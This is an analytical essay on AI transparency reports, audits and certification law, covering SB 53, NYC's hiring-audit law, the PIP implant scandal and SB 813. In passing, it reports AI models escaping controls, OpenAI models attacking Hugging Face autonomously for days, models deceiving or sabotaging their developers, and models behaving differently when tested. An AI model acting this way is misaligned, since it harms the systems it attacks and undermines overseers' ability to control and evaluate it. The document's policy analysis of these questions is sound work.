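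For that edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people then separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A company earns a point for disclosing information, even if nobody has verified it or it reveals alarming test results.

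The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. On average, companies earned only 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, their weakest area, followed by 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample, including Google and OpenAI, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

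The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so transparency seems to have improved and then fallen sharply, but much of the change could come from the method. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies for reports, and many companies disclosed things they had never published before. In 2025, the researchers replaced 55 indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged, making some harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing a language model as capable of "text generation", but the replacement indicator requires a list of the abilities that the developer specifically trained for.

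Other evidence does suggest some decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, although the researchers did not contact exactly the same companies both times. It is reasonable to conclude that some developers became less open, but not that transparency fell by 17 points.

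### What can an outsider test?

Training data matters for copyright and privacy, but someone checking a developer's claims about dangerous capabilities needs other information. The Index shows that companies rarely provided this information in 2025.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The levels of risk at which it would act | 7 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
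| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test the model's abilities. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, including all 50 that were in its training data. It got only 30 of the 50 new questions right, so its score on unfamiliar material is 60%. A reader who sees only the 80% can't calculate the 60%.

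Security concerns can justify withholding the prompts for a biological weapons test, but not the name of the outside evaluator or the threshold at which the company would act. Readers can sometimes find a broken promise without running a test, by comparing two published documents.

### The sentence that started a dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about a month after California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

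The dispute depends on one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its safeguards entry for High cybersecurity risk requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The entry sets no other condition, so on the Midas Project's reading, the High rating alone triggered the safeguards once OpenAI used the model widely inside the company.

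OpenAI's defence relies on the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that a model might escape OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to the card, OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

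The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a company that wants a condition to limit a promise would normally put it in the promise. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since the risk that the safeguards address depends partly on autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, outsiders cannot establish whether the model met the condition. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card's evidence is also mixed. The US government's testers at CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours, but the security company Irregular found that it could not solve any of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

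The card is more helpful on whether OpenAI had the safeguards. In it, OpenAI says that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and concedes that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. The main disagreement was therefore over whether OpenAI had to meet the standard. Two public documents allowed a small watchdog to make a precise allegation in less than a week, which a confidential audit report would not have done, but neither the watchdog nor its readers could settle whether the standard applied to OpenAI.

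California's attorney general can investigate the allegation. When Nolan asked about the case, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There are good reasons to keep an investigation secret, but the public could not tell from this answer whether anyone was pursuing the allegation.

A court might first have to decide which of OpenAI's documents the law makes binding. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to the thresholds in SB 53. The Preparedness Framework predates the law and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If only the governance framework counts, breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework might not violate the duty to follow a published framework. The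 broken promise could still matter if OpenAI had made a misleading statement about it.

### After the Hugging Face attack

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) reported a new argument from Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project. Johnston thought the models clearly had long-range autonomy because they had reportedly acted on their own for days, and he asked where the safeguards were.

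Several experts also thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, though Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not meet this description. A model can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical threshold, but said it would publish a technical report once its review was complete.

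Reports tied to a model's release were of little use here, because one of the two models was unreleased. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack triggered no disclosure duty under SB 53, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. An expert told Fortune (2026) that such a rule might help prevent a disaster but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

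The state has not yet published its own account of the law's first year. Yearly incident reports begin in January 2027, when the attorney general must also start reporting on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Both reports will combine many anonymised cases, so they may show how often problems occur but not whether a particular developer kept its commitments.

### What New York City learned from published audits

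New York City has required publication for longer, and for software much like the CV-ranking vendor's. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers must post the results of a yearly bias audit and tell applicants about the hiring tool.

The audits themselves are fairly easy to compare. As AI Audits USA explains, the auditor divides each group's selection or scoring rate by that of the highest-scoring group. The CV-ranking software would have a ratio of 0.75 for women. A reader could see that this is below 0.80, the common rule of thumb for possible discrimination, without knowing how the software works.

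Audit reports can be hard to find. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The study does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools because recruiters made the real decisions. Employers in both groups publish nothing, and so does an employer that ignores the law.

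A missing report proves a breach only if outsiders can tell that the employer had to publish one. Suppose 300 of the 373 employers without a posted audit did not need one. Then 91 employers had to publish and 18 did, a compliance rate of about 20%. If 370 did not need one, only 21 had to publish and the rate was about 86%. The students' counts fit both cases, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

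The city could have asked employers which tools they used and why they thought the law did not apply. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the responsible city department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, according to AI Audits USA. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

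New York prescribed what an audit must calculate but let employers decide whether they needed one, so an outsider may not know whether a report is missing. California specified which developers must publish but let them write their own promises. An outsider there can have a company's report and still not know whether the company kept its promises.

### Does it matter if the public never reads them?

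Job applicants have gained little from Local Law 144. A study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, found that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits the law requires. System cards are no easier for a casual reader. Free Systems lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, about a third as long as a novel.

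Defenders of transparency reports can reply that the public benefits even if few people read them, just as it benefits when analysts and journalists read company accounts. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a watchdog found the discrepancy, a reporter asked OpenAI and the attorney general's office about it, and lawyers debated the wording. The reports also help employees, because a complaint about a skipped test is much stronger if the company publicly promised to run it.

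Outsiders can use published reports to check compliance more easily for frontier AI than for hiring software. A dozen or so developers release the most capable models, and a small watchdog can read everything they publish. New York has many thousands of employers, and 155 students could check only a few hundred. A regulator has to do most of the reading there, and the Comptroller's review shows that the regulator may do it badly. The duty to publish did at least give the Comptroller's auditors a public standard for judging the same companies again.

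If the reports are really read by specialists, companies could send them privately to regulators and avoid revealing secrets to competitors. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure cannot create the same trust and accountability as publication, and warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on it. New York's experience supports this view, because outside researchers could not have discovered how few employers published their audits if only the city department had been entitled to see them.

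### What makes a report checkable

Both states could make compliance easier to check without requiring companies to reveal much more about their technology. They could require a short standard form alongside the full report, with entries like these.

| Element | Hiring software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Number of applicants and selection rate for each group | Each promise in the framework, marked as met, not met or not applicable |
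| Dates | Period the data covers, date of the audit and version audited | Dates of testing, first wide internal use and release, and the framework version in force |
| Named methods | Whether the rates include all applicants or only qualified ones | Each test, its pass mark and who ran it |
| Reasons for omissions | Why the employer thinks the law does not cover its tool | Why a test is missing, or why the developer used a substitute |

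Requiring reasons for omissions would have helped most in New York. If every large employer had been required to post either an audit or a sentence explaining why it did not need one, outsiders could have seen which of the 373 employers had a reason. Some might have given a false reason, but a regulator can investigate a false statement more easily than silence. Under a similar rule in the Index, a developer that lacks some information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, can still earn the point if it says so and names the company that has it.

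SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify what they redact. But if a developer never ran a test, it has nothing to redact and may not have to mention the test. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained why it thought the safeguards did not apply and admitted that it lacked a robust test. The form would make such explanations routine. OpenAI would also have had to mark the promise as met, not met or not applicable, and if it had written its framework with the form in mind, it would probably have stated the autonomy condition in the promise itself. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California makes as it implements the law.

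Fixed fields go out of date. The Index changed 91 of its 100 indicators after only two editions, and most scores can no longer be compared across years. A state that fixed its form in 2026 might soon be collecting answers about tests that no longer matter. It could instead ask the same few questions every year, such as which tests the developer ran, when, who ran them and whether the model passed, and let the developer name the current tests.

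## How much a certificate or audit proves, and what legal weight it should have

A buyer who relies on a certificate is trusting the auditor to have noticed any serious problem. Suppose 20 of 100 companies break a rule, so a buyer who picks one at random, with no audit, has a 20% chance of choosing a company in breach. If auditors catch half of those 20 and don't wrongly fail anyone, 90 companies pass, and 10 of them (about 11%) are in breach. If auditors catch only a tenth of the 20, 98 companies pass, and 18 of them (about 18%) are in breach.

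| Share of offenders caught | Companies that pass | Still in breach | Share of passes in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| A tenth | 98 | 18 | 18% |
| Half | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| Nine tenths | 82 | 2 | 2% |

A certifier could give the same certificate to every company that passes, including any whose breaches the auditors missed. Changing the wording from "we found no evidence of a breach" to "the company complies" would not change how many of its clients are in breach. A buyer learns more by asking how likely the auditors were to find a breach if there was one.

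A high failure rate doesn't prove that an audit is good, either. If the auditors who catch half the offenders also wrongly fail a tenth of the 80 companies that comply, 82 companies pass and about 12% of them are in breach, slightly more than before. Repeating the audit helps if each visit gives a new chance to find the problem. Three audits that each caught half of the remaining offenders, and wrongly failed no one, would leave two or three of the original 20, or about 3% of the companies that pass. But a company that has hidden a breach from one auditor will probably hide it from the next in the same way.

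### What an AI auditor can miss

A test can measure the wrong thing. Suppose an auditor checks the CV-ranking software by feeding it pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or a woman's first name. The scores match, so the software passes. But it also marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and more of the female applicants than the male ones have taken time off to raise children. The test correctly shows that the software ignores names, but it doesn't detect this disadvantage to women. Letting auditors choose their own tests, as Brundage and colleagues propose, reduces this risk, provided companies cannot tailor their systems to the criteria.

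Auditors can also miss problems because their access is limited. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. An auditor who knows machine learning but not data labelling may not think to ask how the labellers decided which past applicants counted as good hires.

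Chiodo worries that evaluators who work inside a company and talk to its staff every day will make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". An embedded evaluator may therefore find more problems but report them less bluntly. It still seems better for evaluators to have this access, because they cannot report problems they are not allowed to see.

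AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested than in ordinary use.

These weaknesses compound. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the test measures the right thing, a 70% chance that the auditor can reach the relevant evidence, and a 60% chance that the fault shows up during the test. If the three are independent, the auditor catches only about a third of offenders. If 20 of 100 companies are offenders and all the compliant ones pass, about 14% of the companies that pass would be in breach.

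### How long a finding stays true

According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and people start using the system differently. Suppose a vendor updates its product every month, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a breach that nobody notices. A product that complied on the day of the audit has an 11% chance of being in breach after a year and a 30% chance after three years, which is how long an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts.

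Regulators and certifiers have three ways to deal with this.

| Approach | When someone looks again | What it handles well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | On a set date | Slow changes, such as staff turnover and neglected procedures | Anything that happens between visits |
| Reassessment after a substantial modification | When the provider makes a big enough change | New models and new purposes | Many small changes, and changes in how customers use the product |
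| Continuous monitoring | All the time, mostly by software | Sudden shifts in measurable results | Problems that nobody has learned to measure |

A fixed date is easy for a buyer to check but has little to do with how fast the product changes. Reassessment after a substantial modification, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, fits software better. But the provider is usually the first to know about a change and has an interest in calling it minor. The vendor might not know if the retail chain began using the CV-ranking software to choose managers instead of cashiers.

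Continuous monitoring would deal with some of these problems. Each month, the vendor's software could calculate the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's and alert the certifier if it fell below 0.80. The certifier would then learn of a bad update within weeks, although a small employer's ratio might fall below the limit by chance and cause a false alarm. Because the vendor would supply the figures, someone would have to check from time to time that they were genuine. Software also cannot yet measure whether managers listen to people who raise concerns.

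Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic assessments of governance and safety culture, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when one of them fails. A finding about the CV-ranking software might hold only for version 4.2, for shop-floor jobs, and while the monthly ratio stays above the limit. A buyer could then see that a finding had lapsed without waiting for the certifier to withdraw it.

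### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) presents a method for catching problems earlier. The paper uses "audit" for an examination of a system's results, usually after release. It uses "assurance" for a broader examination, by an outsider, of both the results and the process behind them, ideally after each stage of development.

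The assessor starts by finding the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of the affected community. A chart shows how responsible each role is for each stage, from deciding to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor interviews these people with a prepared set of questions and collects data, code, models and documents.

A scoring guide then rates the process and the outcome separately on each topic, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, on whether the AI suits the organisation, the process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today. The outcome is lagging if the old way is better than the AI in every relevant respect. A team could therefore score well on process and badly on outcome.

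The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. Three range from failing to meet baseline expectations to following best practice, and the fourth is for cases in which the assessor did not have enough access to judge. The fourth grade is sensible because it allows an assessor who saw too little to report that instead of issuing a weak pass.

Two of the researchers tried the method on two real systems, in interviews of one to two hours each. The first system was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. They revised their questions after this trial. The second system was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people, including three users. The researchers also gave six experts in AI auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

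The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model alone would probably have missed. Leaders at the private company had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted concrete information about how the tool affected people but could not get it. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost. Kim and colleagues concluded that if an organisation can afford only one outside assessment, it should have it early, while the tool is still easy to change and people remember the reasons for their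 decisions.

The trials do not show how many problems the method misses, because nobody had a complete list of the faults in either system. The researchers also did not collect data on outcomes, such as model performance, so they tested the interviews far more thoroughly than the half of the method that examines results. An assessor who applied the framework strictly to that evidence might have had to give the grade for inadequate access. Both reviews were retrospective, the owner of one system had already shut it down, and neither review included people affected by the AI.

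Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their evidence exploratory. They say a real test of effectiveness would require randomly assigning organisations to use the method and following them for years. A quicker test would be to plant known faults in a system and count how many the assessors find. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, partly funded the study, which is another reason for outsiders to test the method. Even so, the method has more evidence behind it than most such tools. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

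The experts mostly thought the method was sound, but one considered it too general and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some expected different assessors to reach different judgements. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance.

### The company that hid its silicone

Certification failed to protect women who received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For more than seven years, PIP filled implants with unapproved industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, kept certifying the company. PIP sold close to a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. About 30,000 French women had them, and more than 18,000 had them removed.

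TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design documents, which specified an approved gel made by NuSil, and in March 2004 it issued a certificate valid for five years. Both certificates could have been accurate about PIP's paperwork, because PIP had a suitable design and suitable procedures, even though it did not follow them. Assessments under Annex VII of the EU's AI Act have a similar two-part structure.

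Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never recorded a breach. Every visit between 1998 and 2008 that the courts examined was announced in advance. *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a ruling by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, describes how staff switched production back to the approved gel before each of these visits and hid all signs of the industrial silicone. More announced visits would probably have missed the fraud too. French health inspectors discovered it in March 2010.

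The auditors could have caught PIP without testing any silicone. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes the company's purchasing records. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but did not falsify its records of purchases from NuSil. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have found this evidence. They could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

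TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from PIP's many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. It also pointed out that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009, so nothing had suggested fraud. The argument is reasonable for a shortfall of perhaps 10%, but much less convincing for a year with no purchases.

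AI auditors could make similar comparisons. If the CV-ranking vendor released 30 versions in a year and has bias tests for 22 of them, the auditor can see that something is wrong without understanding the model. The auditor could also ask a few customers which version they are running. These checks take little effort, and they work because the company would have to falsify two sets of records, one of which may belong to someone else.

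### What the courts expected of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do under the medical devices directive of the time. The court held in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But they did have a duty to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations.

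The judges also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and that when a patient can claim compensation from one depends on national law. In the 2020 case, a health insurer wanted to recover the cost of operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof decided that patients had no claim under the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because that contract served PIP's interest in selling its implants. But the court held that a notified body could be liable under the general law on wrongful harm, and sent the case back to a lower court.

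French judges eventually went further. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that a court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in July 2015, and that the Cour de cassation ordered a retrial in October 2018. In February 2021, the Aix court found TÜV Rheinland liable in two other cases. The court's press statement, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), explains that known concerns about breast implants called for extra vigilance, and that checking the purchasing records would have revealed an obvious mismatch. The auditors would then have had to investigate further, particularly through surprise visits.

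The court confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 women because their documents did not prove they had the certified model. In a separate decision two years later, it ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

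In May 2023 the Cour de cassation reviewed one of the 2021 rulings. It upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had neglected its duties, but overturned the part on compensation and sent it to another court to reconsider. The lower court had held the company liable for implants sold from April 2001, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. So a certifier that misses a fraud may not be liable for all the harm the fraud causes, especially harm from before the evidence appeared.

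These rulings concern an older law on medical devices, and courts may read the AI Act differently. If they apply the same duty, they will have to decide what counts as a warning sign. The French courts treated records available to the auditors as a warning sign, whether or not anyone had noticed what was in them. Under that rule, an AI certifier could not defend itself by saying it never compared the list of releases with the list of tests.

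### What a certificate can do for the company that holds it

PIP's managers were convicted of aggravated deception and fraud despite the company's certificates. But a legislature can give the holder of a certificate or audit some legal advantage, and the possible advantages vary widely in strength.

| Legal effect | Example | What it does | Who suffers most if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
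| Relevant evidence | SB 813 as California enacted it | A court weighs the audit with everything else | Depends on the other evidence |
| Presumption of conformity | EU harmonised standards | Authorities must show that the company does not comply | The public, until authorities act |
| Presumption of reasonable care | A 2025 version of SB 813 | An injured person must overcome the presumption | The injured person |
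| Affirmative defence | SB 813 in March 2025 | A certified developer can defeat some claims | The injured person |

The EU's presumption of conformity, which needs no certificate, resembles a rule in the old medical devices directive. The directive required notified bodies to presume that a quality system met the requirements if it implemented the relevant standards, but they still had to visit the manufacturer and make sure it applied the system. Such a presumption is reasonable for the design of procedures, which a standard can describe in detail, but it should never extend to whether anyone follows them. If a vendor of hiring software claims to follow EN 18286, a regulator's investigation may be the first outside check on its practice.

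California considered giving certification a stronger legal effect. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer would have had an affirmative defence against certain claims. Such a defence defeats a claim even if everything the injured person says is true. The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described it as civil immunity.

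A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which applied if the AI held a certificate when the injury happened, according to the official summary on Plural Policy, a website that tracks bills. An injured person could still win by proving carelessness. Ordinary negligence cases already require that proof, so the practical difference would have depended on how much extra evidence judges demanded. A developer might also have benefited from an assessment that was long out of date, because the test was whether the AI held a certificate on the day of the injury.

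The final act has neither rule. In the text on GovBuddy, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The act also does not make anyone liable solely for failing to meet such a standard. A developer might cite an audit as a sign of care, while an injured person might point to a warning in the audit report that the developer ignored. The wording makes the fact of the audit relevant but does not mention the result, so a company could try to get credit for an audit that went badly, though a sensible judge would want to read the findings.

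### The argument over safe harbours

A rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions is called a safe harbour. (Brundage and colleagues use the term for something else, namely protection for people who do safety research and audits in good faith, and they want it to avoid leaving a gap in liability.)

The best argument for a safe harbour is that companies need a reason to be audited. An audit costs money, takes staff time and may produce a list of faults that lawyers can use against the company. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented legal protection as the reward for developers who voluntarily met the certifiers' standards. Kim and colleagues found that companies currently have little incentive to seek outside assurance. After the listed provisions no longer included the protection, the trade association TechNet complained that the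 bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). TechNet had other objections, but it was probably right on this point, because a developer with no customers asking for an audit has little to gain from the final act.

A certificate need not be permanent. Under the version of the bill that the Senate passed, certified developers would have faced continued monitoring, and certifiers could have revoked a certificate at any time. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, argued that expert bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature can update a law. That is plausible, and faster updates would make a safe harbour less likely to reward outdated practice.

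The main objection is that developers could buy the protection cheaply. Suppose a developer expects to pay $5 million a year in compensation, and a certificate would halve that, saving it $2.5 million a year. If a shallow audit costs $300,000, a thorough one costs $1 million and both earn the same protection, the developer saves $700,000 by choosing the shallow one. Certifiers who depend on fees would have a reason to offer it. The law would then give developers a reason to buy certificates, but not to buy audits that are better at finding problems. The developer would also have less reason to fix dangers that the standard does not mention, because it would pay less for the harm they caused.

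A judge should also be more doubtful of a certificate than a buyer would be, because a judge sees only the cases in which something has gone wrong. Of the 90 companies that passed the audit that catches half of offenders, 10 are in breach and 80 are not. If a company in breach has a 5% chance of injuring someone in a given year and a company that complies has a 1% chance, the first group causes an average of 0.5 injuries a year and the second 0.8. The companies in breach would then be only 11% of those certified but cause about 38% of the injuries.

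By January 2026, the bill's unusually broad opposition included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as well as the Consumer Attorneys of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Children's Advocacy Institute. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against deciding too early what rules should exist and who certifies that companies are making a good-faith effort. The warning is fair, because a safe harbour makes a standard much harder to replace when companies that have paid to meet it will defend it.

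### How much evidence each effect needs

Treating an audit as relevant evidence requires the least rigor, because a court can discount a weak audit as long as it can recognize the weakness. The audit report should therefore identify the version examined, the dates, the tests, and anything the company withheld. An injured person's lawyers would need to see the full report, since a redacted summary could leave out the passage that matters. California's rule suits the evidence AI auditors can currently provide.

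A presumption of conformity needs a standard precise enough for someone to show that a vendor has broken it. If the standard only requires the vendor to "address" bias, a regulator will struggle to rebut the presumption, however large the gap between the system's results for men and women. The presumption also needs a regulator with the staff to investigate. Where both exist, a mistaken presumption does limited damage because the regulator can order a correction or a recall.

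Before a legislature lets an audit create a presumption of reasonable care in court, it should find out how often the audit catches offenders. It could do this by repeating a random sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or by planting faults to see whether auditors find them. If the audit caught nine tenths of offenders, companies in breach would cause about 11% of the injuries in the example above, instead of 38%. The audit should also have examined the kind of harm that occurred. A security audit of the CV-ranking software is no reason to presume that the vendor took care to avoid discrimination. If the vendor updated the software after the audit, the presumption should apply only if someone checked that the update did not affect the finding.

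Making certification an affirmative defence would require evidence that AI auditors cannot yet produce. The defence would defeat an injured person's claim even if they clearly proved that the developer was careless, so auditors would have to catch almost everything, including deliberate deception. Only the highest of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose is meant to rule out serious deception, and in January 2026 they considered that level not yet feasible. The law would also need to give injured people another source of compensation, such as developer-funded insurance or a right to sue the certifier. The breast implant maker PIP was insolvent by the time most of its victims went to court, which is partly why the certifier's liability mattered so much to them.

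A legislature that wants more companies to hire auditors could more safely encourage this by reducing regulatory fines for companies that had a thorough audit and acted on the results, without limiting claims for compensation. If the auditor missed something, the state would lose part of a fine, but the injured person could still recover the full loss. The fines in the state laws on frontier AI are too small for a reduction to be much of an incentive, so a legislature would have to raise them first.
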